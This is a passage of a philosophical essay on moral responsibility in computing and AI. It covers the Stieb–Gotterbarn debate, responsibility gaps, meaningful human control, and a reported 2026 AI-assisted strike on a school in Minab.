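Stieb (2008) wrote *A critique of positive responsibility in computing* to defend programmers against "vague, counterproductive, and impossible ideals". *Science and Engineering Ethics*, which had also published Gotterbarn's article, printed the critique in the same issue as three replies, from Gotterbarn, the psychologist Chuck Huff and the computer scientist Keith Miller. Stieb answered them in 2009, and this section relies on his summaries of their arguments. Ladd was hardly the target at first. Stieb's original article cites Ladd's essay against professional codes, but the essay on computers and responsibility appears only among the references of the 2009 answer.

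#### The missing list of harms

Stieb objected that Gotterbarn makes computer professionals answerable for an "undisclosed list" of undesirable events. Gotterbarn replied in *Once more unto the Breach* (2008) that this was not his view. His earlier article mostly supports him, since it mentions undesirable events when describing developers' excuses and the malpractice model, not when defining positive responsibility. Stieb's objection would be serious against a system of penalties, because people should know in advance what they can be punished for. But a duty to have regard for people could not come with a complete list, any more than a parent's duty to a child could.

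But Gotterbarn also wants to hold Joanne accountable for her failings, so he should give her some idea of what counts as a failing. The same problem is worse for Ladd, because none of his quoted remarks limits how remote responsibility can be.

Stieb also objects to the claim that people who truly understand responsibility could avoid most if not all computer disasters. Gotterbarn disowned this claim too. He was technically right to do so, since his prediction covered only the disasters he had listed, but Stieb's reading is understandable.

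Miller (2008), in *Critiquing a critique*, still thought that Stieb had raised a real issue about what attitude developers should take to bugs. In 2001 Gotterbarn had listed "no program can be proven to be error free" as an excuse. It is one if a developer says it about an untested change, but some errors survive careful testing, and then a better attitude would not have helped. This objection doesn't apply to Ladd, who allowed for disastrous errors and wanted humans to be able to take back control when one occurred.

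#### Social needs and altruism

Stieb has a stronger case when he says that these ideals make it mandatory to satisfy social needs and equate ethics with a kind of altruism. He understands self-interest in roughly Aristotle's sense, as a full and active life according to reason and virtue, so he isn't defending greed. Some of what Gotterbarn wrote supports the objection. Besides the demand to maximize positive effects, he had written that professional responsibility includes "the ethically commendable". People usually call an act commendable because nobody was obliged to do it. If commendable acts become part of the job, a developer who does careful work and nothing more has fallen short.

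Huff (2008) took up Stieb's phrase in the subtitle of *It is Not All Straw, But it Can Catch Fire*, "In Defense of Impossible ...". He cites Reinhold Niebuhr, a theologian who thought that an ideal nobody can fully live up to is still relevant to how people should act. This seems right about ideals, since a doctor may aim to cure every patient and be a better doctor for it. But it doesn't follow that a profession may require what nobody can do, or reproach its members for failing to do it.

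Huff's other research illustrates the difference. *Good Computing* (Huff, 2008) reports on interviews with 24 moral exemplars in British and Scandinavian computing, chosen with the help of a panel that included Gotterbarn. One criterion was a willingness to risk one's self-interest for one's moral values. This is a sensible criterion for choosing exemplars, but it would be unreasonable to make it a condition of employing a programmer.

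Ladd's notion of positive responsibility is much less demanding, at least as Gotterbarn reports it. A driver can have regard for pedestrians without giving up her journey for them. The altruism objection therefore applies to the professional duty that Gotterbarn adds and hardly at all to Ladd's notion.

#### Who decides what society needs

Stieb adds that social needs are debatable and that nobody has the authority to impose their own view of them. Miller agreed that the goals of the profession and the public good were significant questions, but that doesn't answer them. The best answer is in the NewLand case, where Gotterbarn's professional must try to persuade upper management, who remain free to refuse, and so imposes nothing on them. A professional society can also set requirements for its own members. But adopting a code can't settle what the public needs, and Gotterbarn relies on a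 code to define professional responsibility.

Ladd may be closer to Stieb here than to Gotterbarn, because he called the quest for a code of professional ethics an intellectual and moral confusion. Positive responsibility in Ladd's sense also concerns the people whom one's actions affect, so no one has to determine what society as a whole needs.

#### Whether it changes anything

Stieb says that positive responsibility is difficult to apply and does not effectively change computing practice. It isn't always difficult to apply, since the X-ray programmer only had to ask what might be under the device when it came down. Harder cases involve conflicting obligations. Gotterbarn and Miller have worked through three such cases, one fictional and two from news reports, to show engineers how to use the Software Engineering Code to make decisions.

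Worked examples can make a notion easier to apply, but they do not show that developers who adopt it behave differently. Huff's exemplars do not show this either. Those he calls craftspersons focused on users and their needs, much as Gotterbarn would want, but the panel was looking for people with moral commitments. One would need to compare similar teams, only some of which had learned to think this way, and none of the replies seems to have offered such a comparison. Stieb offered none either, as far as his abstracts show, so his claim that practice does not change is about as unsupported as Gotterbarn's prediction. This objection applies fully to Ladd, who gave developers even less to work with.

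#### Efficient and moral engineering

Stieb's last objection is that positive responsibility confuses good engineering in the sense of efficient engineering with good engineering in the moral sense. Gotterbarn does not confuse the two in the X-ray case, where he argues that it was not enough for the program to be accurate and meet its specification. The objection has some force against the case of Joanne, on which Gotterbarn spends the most time, because her screens were only hard to use, and it seems heavy-handed to call that a moral failure. It has little force against Ladd's definition, which doesn't mention efficiency.

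Huff responded that Stieb's "profitable misreading" of Gotterbarn showed the "moral ecology" of organizations "dedicated narrowly to financial success". He uses "moral ecology" for the fairly stable but always negotiated values and procedures of a profession, organization or work group. He thought that ecologies centred on customers or quality were more important. His response may be a fair guess about where views like Stieb's are common, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

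Stieb answered in 2009 that no moral ecology can be shown to be more important than the others. This is hard to believe when comparing a workplace where people ask where the patient is with one where they don't. It also weakens his own position, because if no ecology is better than another, he has little basis for objecting to a profession that chooses Gotterbarn's ideals for itself.

Stieb also argued that a "hyper-inflated" reading of Gotterbarn's and Ladd's views persists, even though Gotterbarn had explicitly rejected it. This concedes a good deal, because if Gotterbarn rejects the inflated view, objections to it apply only to other people's readings of him, or at most to a few overstated sentences in his 2001 article. Adding Ladd's name at this stage did little to improve the argument, since Ladd had not predicted an end to disasters or, judging by the quoted passages, set a higher standard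 for professionals.

### How far a developer's duty reaches

The question that remains from the exchange is how hard developers must try to anticipate the ways people will use their systems, or the bugs in their code, when no single programmer understands the whole system. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits this question to Stieb and Miller. Its author, Noorman, turns to the business ethicist Kirsten Martin for an answer. In *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (published in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2019), Martin (2017) argues that responsibility comes with the decision to sell into a particular setting.

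On this view, a company that sells software for assessing the risk that defendants will reoffend has chosen to become involved in court decisions. It knows how it designed the software, and it is in a unique position to build in assumptions about what the software should do. It therefore takes on an obligation to understand what matters in court, and it is responsible if the scores are biased.

Martin also holds companies accountable for how they divide a decision between people and the algorithm. The more a designer excludes other people from a decision, the less the designer can shift responsibility to them. For example, if a company designed its risk-score software so that a judge could not take responsibility for the result, perhaps by keeping the calculation secret, Martin would hold the company accountable even if it responded to criticism by saying that the judge made the decision.

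This is a better limit than any in Ladd or Gotterbarn, because a company can know in advance which settings it is selling into. It gives the right result for the X-ray device, since anyone who sells equipment for a radiology room should expect patients in it. But as Noorman points out in her entry, it leaves open what companies owe outside the intended setting. Her example is the mobile phone, which people have used in roadside bombs. The limit is also least helpful for general-purpose products, which have no particular setting. And because it is about companies, it doesn't settle how much of the responsibility belongs to an employee like Joanne, who did not decide what to sell or to whom.

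Noorman makes the connection between Martin and Gotterbarn. Martin's abstract doesn't mention Ladd, and the resemblance between their views isn't evidence that she drew on him.

### Principle 2.2 of the ACM Code

Gotterbarn returned to Ladd more than twenty years later, with Marty Wolf, a computer scientist at Bemidji State University. In *Closing the AI Responsibility Gap with the Code of Ethics*, an extended abstract for the ETHICOMP conference in Logroño, Spain, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2024) connect Ladd's distinction with the ACM's 2018 code. They argue that people who discuss responsibility for AI are repeating a mistake of the 1960s, when the industry responded to failed software by asking whom to blame.

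Gotterbarn and Wolf cite Ladd for the positive alternative and Principle 2.2 for guidance on how to practise it. Under this principle, professional competence begins with technical knowledge and "awareness of the social context in which their work may be deployed". They take this to mean that professionals must apply the standards of their field and try to avoid negative ethical impacts that they can anticipate. This duty is more modest than maximizing positive effects, and it partly answers Stieb's complaint about impossible ideals because it excludes impacts that nobody could have anticipated. Developers can still disagree about how much effort they must put into anticipating impacts, so the scope of the duty is not fully settled.

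As an example of designing with ethical problems in mind, Gotterbarn and Wolf describe criminal intelligence systems for international police work, which one of them helped to develop. The designers attached a "reliability tag" to all data, so that an officer could see how far to trust it, and kept logs that tied each change to the user who made it. The tag is a good example of concern for people whom false information might harm. The logs serve both of Ladd's notions of responsibility, because they help to reveal bias in the system's inferences and would also help an investigator looking for someone to blame.

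They draw the connection between Ladd and Principle 2.2 themselves. They don't claim that the Code's drafters had Ladd in mind, and a requirement to be aware of social context is too common to suggest that the drafters did. They also keep some of the optimism that Stieb disliked, since they expect positive responsibility to "reduce or even eliminate" the AI responsibility gap.

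## Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control: how far Ladd's ideas reach

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, named the problem that Gotterbarn and Wolf hope to solve. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argued that learning machines will cause some harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Matthias does not cite Ladd, who had told investigators to presume that someone is responsible. The two seem to disagree, although they may mean different things by "responsible".

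### Matthias's argument

Matthias assumes that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. A manufacturer passes control to the operator by supplying a manual that describes what the machine will do. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Society then accepts the loss and spreads the cost.

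Matthias then argues that neither makers nor operators control what a learning machine does. In conventional programming, the programmer writes every line, and every error is the programmer's. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which he thought people could not interpret directly, so its maker can only test and observe it. In reinforcement learning, the machine keeps changing by trial and error after it is installed, and some errors are part of how it learns. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. A human supervisor cannot help if the machine is much faster or better informed than the supervisor.

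In Matthias's elevator example, a system that learns a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. If people are responsible only for what they control, then nobody is responsible for the wait, because nobody controlled it. Matthias adds that society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the work, so its morality and law will have to deal with the responsibility gap.

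Some of his examples support him better than others. One is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it err toward false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. The false alarms are therefore errors that people chose to accept, as with the skin-cancer detector that Cooper and colleagues discuss, and the designers controlled that choice. A better example is the robot pet that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer may never have thought of galloping, though it could presumably have limited the speed of a toy meant for homes with children.

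### What Ladd would reject

Ladd could accept nearly everything Matthias says about how these machines work, but he would reject the idea that responsibility requires control over the machine's particular action. For Ladd, responsibility is often indirect and remote, and people who hand a task to a computer are responsible for that decision. Matthias almost concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such an elevator without properly advertising its dangers. Ladd would consider this the main point, but Matthias calls it "a different point".

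Whether this closes the gap depends on the case. Suppose the robot pet's manufacturer never thought about children. It then failed to have regard for them, and it is also to blame, because it controlled how it designed and tested the toy. This case never involved a responsibility gap, and anyone who found one had not investigated enough.

But suppose the manufacturer tested the pet around children for a year, limited its speed and warned the parents, and the pet still hurt a child. The manufacturer owes the family an explanation and ought to change the design, but nobody deserves blame. In this case, calling the manufacturer responsible in Ladd's sense moves the discussion from blame to duty and does not close Matthias's gap, which is a gap in blame.

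That may not be a disaster. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept the same of robots if the tolerance for failure is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some harms will have no culprit. But they object that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that Simpson and Müller's standard would let engineers judge their own work. Courts hearing medical negligence cases have become less willing to rely on doctors alone to say what is reasonable. The objection is a good reason not to let engineers set the standard, but it doesn't show that learning machines need different moral rules from bridges.

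Some philosophers deny that the technology produces a responsibility gap. Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that if a gap appears, human choices will have created it, not technological complexity. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. Johnson's view fits well with Ladd's, since a company that releases a machine whose behavior it can't predict has chosen to do so.

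Relying on flexibility is risky because people can adapt their practices unfairly. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone, in which a pilot or maintenance worker with little control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure. Ladd's presumption carries the same danger, because an investigator who is sure that someone is responsible may settle for blaming the person closest to the failure.

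### Machines as moral agents

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders wanted to free people from the search that Ladd recommended. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. It must be able to respond to its surroundings, change its state without a stimulus, and change the rules that govern those changes. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. The observer can then define a moral threshold over those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

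Floridi and Sanders compare artificial agents to dogs, according to the current encyclopedia entry. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life, and an owner can correct a dog that damages property, but people generally don't hold dogs morally responsible. Similarly, engineers can modify or delete a program that behaves badly. Floridi and Sanders think that people who accept this will be "less likely to assign responsibility at any cost".

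They would call such a program accountable but not responsible. This is an odd use of "accountable", since a deleted program hasn't answered to anyone. Deleting it may usefully protect the next person, as replacing a faulty brake does, but the people the program harmed still don't know why anyone put it to use.

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson objects that treating computers as independent moral agents disconnects their behavior from the people who create and deploy them. On the traditional account of action she uses, an agent's mental states, including an intention to act, cause a bodily event that affects someone. She thinks computers can meet every condition except having the mental states. Two people may have the same beliefs and desires about a third, but only one may form the intention to shoot. That intention comes from the person's freedom, and she thinks computers have nothing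 like it.

But computers are not morally neutral either, because their designers made them ready to behave in certain ways. Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She says the same about a program that breaks into computers and learns better ways of doing it. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but she concludes from this only that they are engaged in "risky behavior" and ought to be careful.

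This directly answers Matthias, though Johnson doesn't mention him. He treats unpredictability as an excuse, whereas she treats it as something designers and users knowingly bring about. Her answer works best when they know they are taking a risk. It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so it would not settle the case of the careful robot-pet manufacturer.

Her claim that computers can never be moral agents is less secure. She says nobody can know whether a neural network's unpredictability resembles human freedom, but then concludes that computers cannot have the intentions that come from freedom. The practical objection doesn't depend on this claim, because designers could still be responsible for releasing a program even if it were a moral agent. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, another reply to Floridi and Sanders, argues that the designer bears full responsibility for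 an agent that can't modify the table controlling it. That seems right, but Matthias was worried about machines that can modify themselves.

Floridi later moved somewhat closer to Ladd. In papers from 2013 and 2016, which the current encyclopedia entry summarizes, he considers harms that arise from many individually neutral actions. He proposes starting from the person harmed and then getting everyone who contributed to change their behavior, whatever they intended. His proposal resembles Ladd's attention to the people affected, but Floridi includes artificial contributors, an idea Ladd would have called nonsense.

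Neither Floridi and Sanders's 2004 paper nor Johnson's 2006 paper cites Ladd. Philosophers are still debating Floridi and Sanders's theory of "mindless morality". *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) assesses it as a basis for attributing moral agency to AI.

### Tracking and tracing

Another response is to design systems so that the gap doesn't arise. In the debate over autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they lacked a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that having a human in the loop isn't enough, because that person might only press a button whenever a light goes on.

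Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop people from acting on reasons they accept, and brainwashing can make them act on somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act and derive two necessary conditions for control.

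Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons. This is tested using an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a military system that judges whether children are present at a target would have to report children if they were there and report none if they were not. Being right once is not enough. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well, but it relied on snow in the background and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A military system must also act on what it detects, so that its behavior changes when its users' moral reasons do.

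Tracking doesn't guarantee good behavior. A commander who sees a military advantage in an unlawful attack might deliberately use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what the commander wants, so it is under meaningful human control, and the commander is clearly culpable.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver too drunk to act responsibly is still responsible for having decided to drink before driving.

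Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a system could fail this condition even though nobody meant to misuse it. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. No single person understands both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use, so there is "arguably a responsibility gap".

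Ladd would probably recognize the attitude of the programmers, who treat the weapon's use as not their job. On his account, they were responsible all along, because they knew the weapon's limits and could have made sure the commanders did too. This seems to describe the programmers better than saying there is a responsibility gap. It is less clear what he would say about commanders who had no opportunity to learn those limits.

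The tracing condition is also less demanding than positive responsibility in one respect, because one well-informed person can satisfy it even if everyone else is indifferent. It also does not require the power to intervene, which Ladd wanted wherever an error could be disastrous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open the possibility that a future weapon could stay under control without anyone approving each attack, if people restrict it to suitable operations. They thought the weapons of 2018 could not meet this standard on an unpredictable battlefield.

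Their aims are closer to Ladd's than these conditions suggest. They write that tracing is for more than "finding someone to blame", because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. But they cite Ladd only once, in a list of writers on computers and robots who they say had not used philosophical theories of control. The citation is evidence that they knew of Ladd's work, but not that they took either condition from it.

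### The active responsibility gap

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Matthias identified only one of four responsibility gaps, the gap in culpability. In the second, people may be unable to explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor can't say why an AI system produced a diagnosis. In the third, public officials may be unable to explain decisions to citizens, because programmers and private contractors now make many of the choices that matter. The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, which they define as a duty to promote certain shared goals and values. It arises when people who design, control or use AI are not sufficiently aware of their obligations to others, or are not able or motivated to meet them.

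They give the example of a manager who sincerely believes that the company's products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that limiting any damage to people's privacy or well-being is not the manager's job. Another example is soldiers who know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but use it unlawfully because they lack training or can't resist pressure from their superiors.

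In the current encyclopedia entry, Noorman writes that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe active responsibility "in much the same way as positive responsibility". But their paper does not cite Ladd, and it takes the distinction between active and passive responsibility from Mark Bovens.

The two notions have a lot in common, but active responsibility is only forward-looking, whereas positive responsibility also applies after a harm. A gap in active responsibility also leaves everyone's duties unchanged. The manager still has these duties but doesn't recognize them. Ladd could say that the manager lacks regard for others, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say more about why. They cite Udo Pesch's observation that engineers may not know whether they are supposed to be scientists, technicians or business people. If such confusion is the cause, telling engineers to be more responsible will not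 help much, and changing their training and incentives makes more sense.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also offer some help with identifying who is responsible. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the operator on board, who had failed to intervene. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci ask whose plans and goals shaped what the car did, and so add Uber, which was testing unsafe features on public roads, and the state authorities, who had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. Ladd would have agreed that the operator's failure didn't clear the others, but his quoted remarks give no such method for identifying them. The method doesn't entirely answer Stieb's complaint that the duty has no limit, particularly since Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that people should "ideally" contribute to others' well-being as well as avoid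 harming them.

### The school in Minab

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows what an investigator would need to find out under each of these ideas. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike in the war killed about 120 children at the school. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

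Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026).

To assign blame, an investigator has to establish who approved the target, who supplied the old intelligence, who ignored the warnings, and what each of them could reasonably have known and done. Knowing that a human made the final decision is not enough, because that person might have had a minute to decide and no sign that the information was out of date. If the press reports are right, though, this is probably not the kind of gap that Matthias described, because people control whether they update intelligence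 and heed warnings.

Positive responsibility requires a wider inquiry. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages at least one every minute and a half. Many teams may have been working at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. But an investigator should ask whether the people who planned that pace considered how many targets their staff could properly check. The suppliers' statements answer only some of the questions Ladd would ask them. Even if Palantir's software worked as designed, he would want to know whether the company considered what would happen when users gave it old data. He would also ask what Anthropic did to find out how the military was using its model, although secrecy may have limited what it could learn, and what all of them have changed since.

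Tracking depends on whether the system and its users would have acted differently because the building was a school. Investigators could try to reconstruct the decision with current imagery to see whether the target would have been rejected. If the intelligence was too old to show a school, the result would have been the same whether or not children were inside, and the system failed in much the same way as the classifier that looked for snow.

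Tracing would require at least one person who understood how unreliable the information could be and knew that they would have to answer for the strike. The reported warnings suggest that somebody understood the problem. If that person had no say in the strike, and the people who approved it trusted the system too much, perhaps nobody met both requirements.
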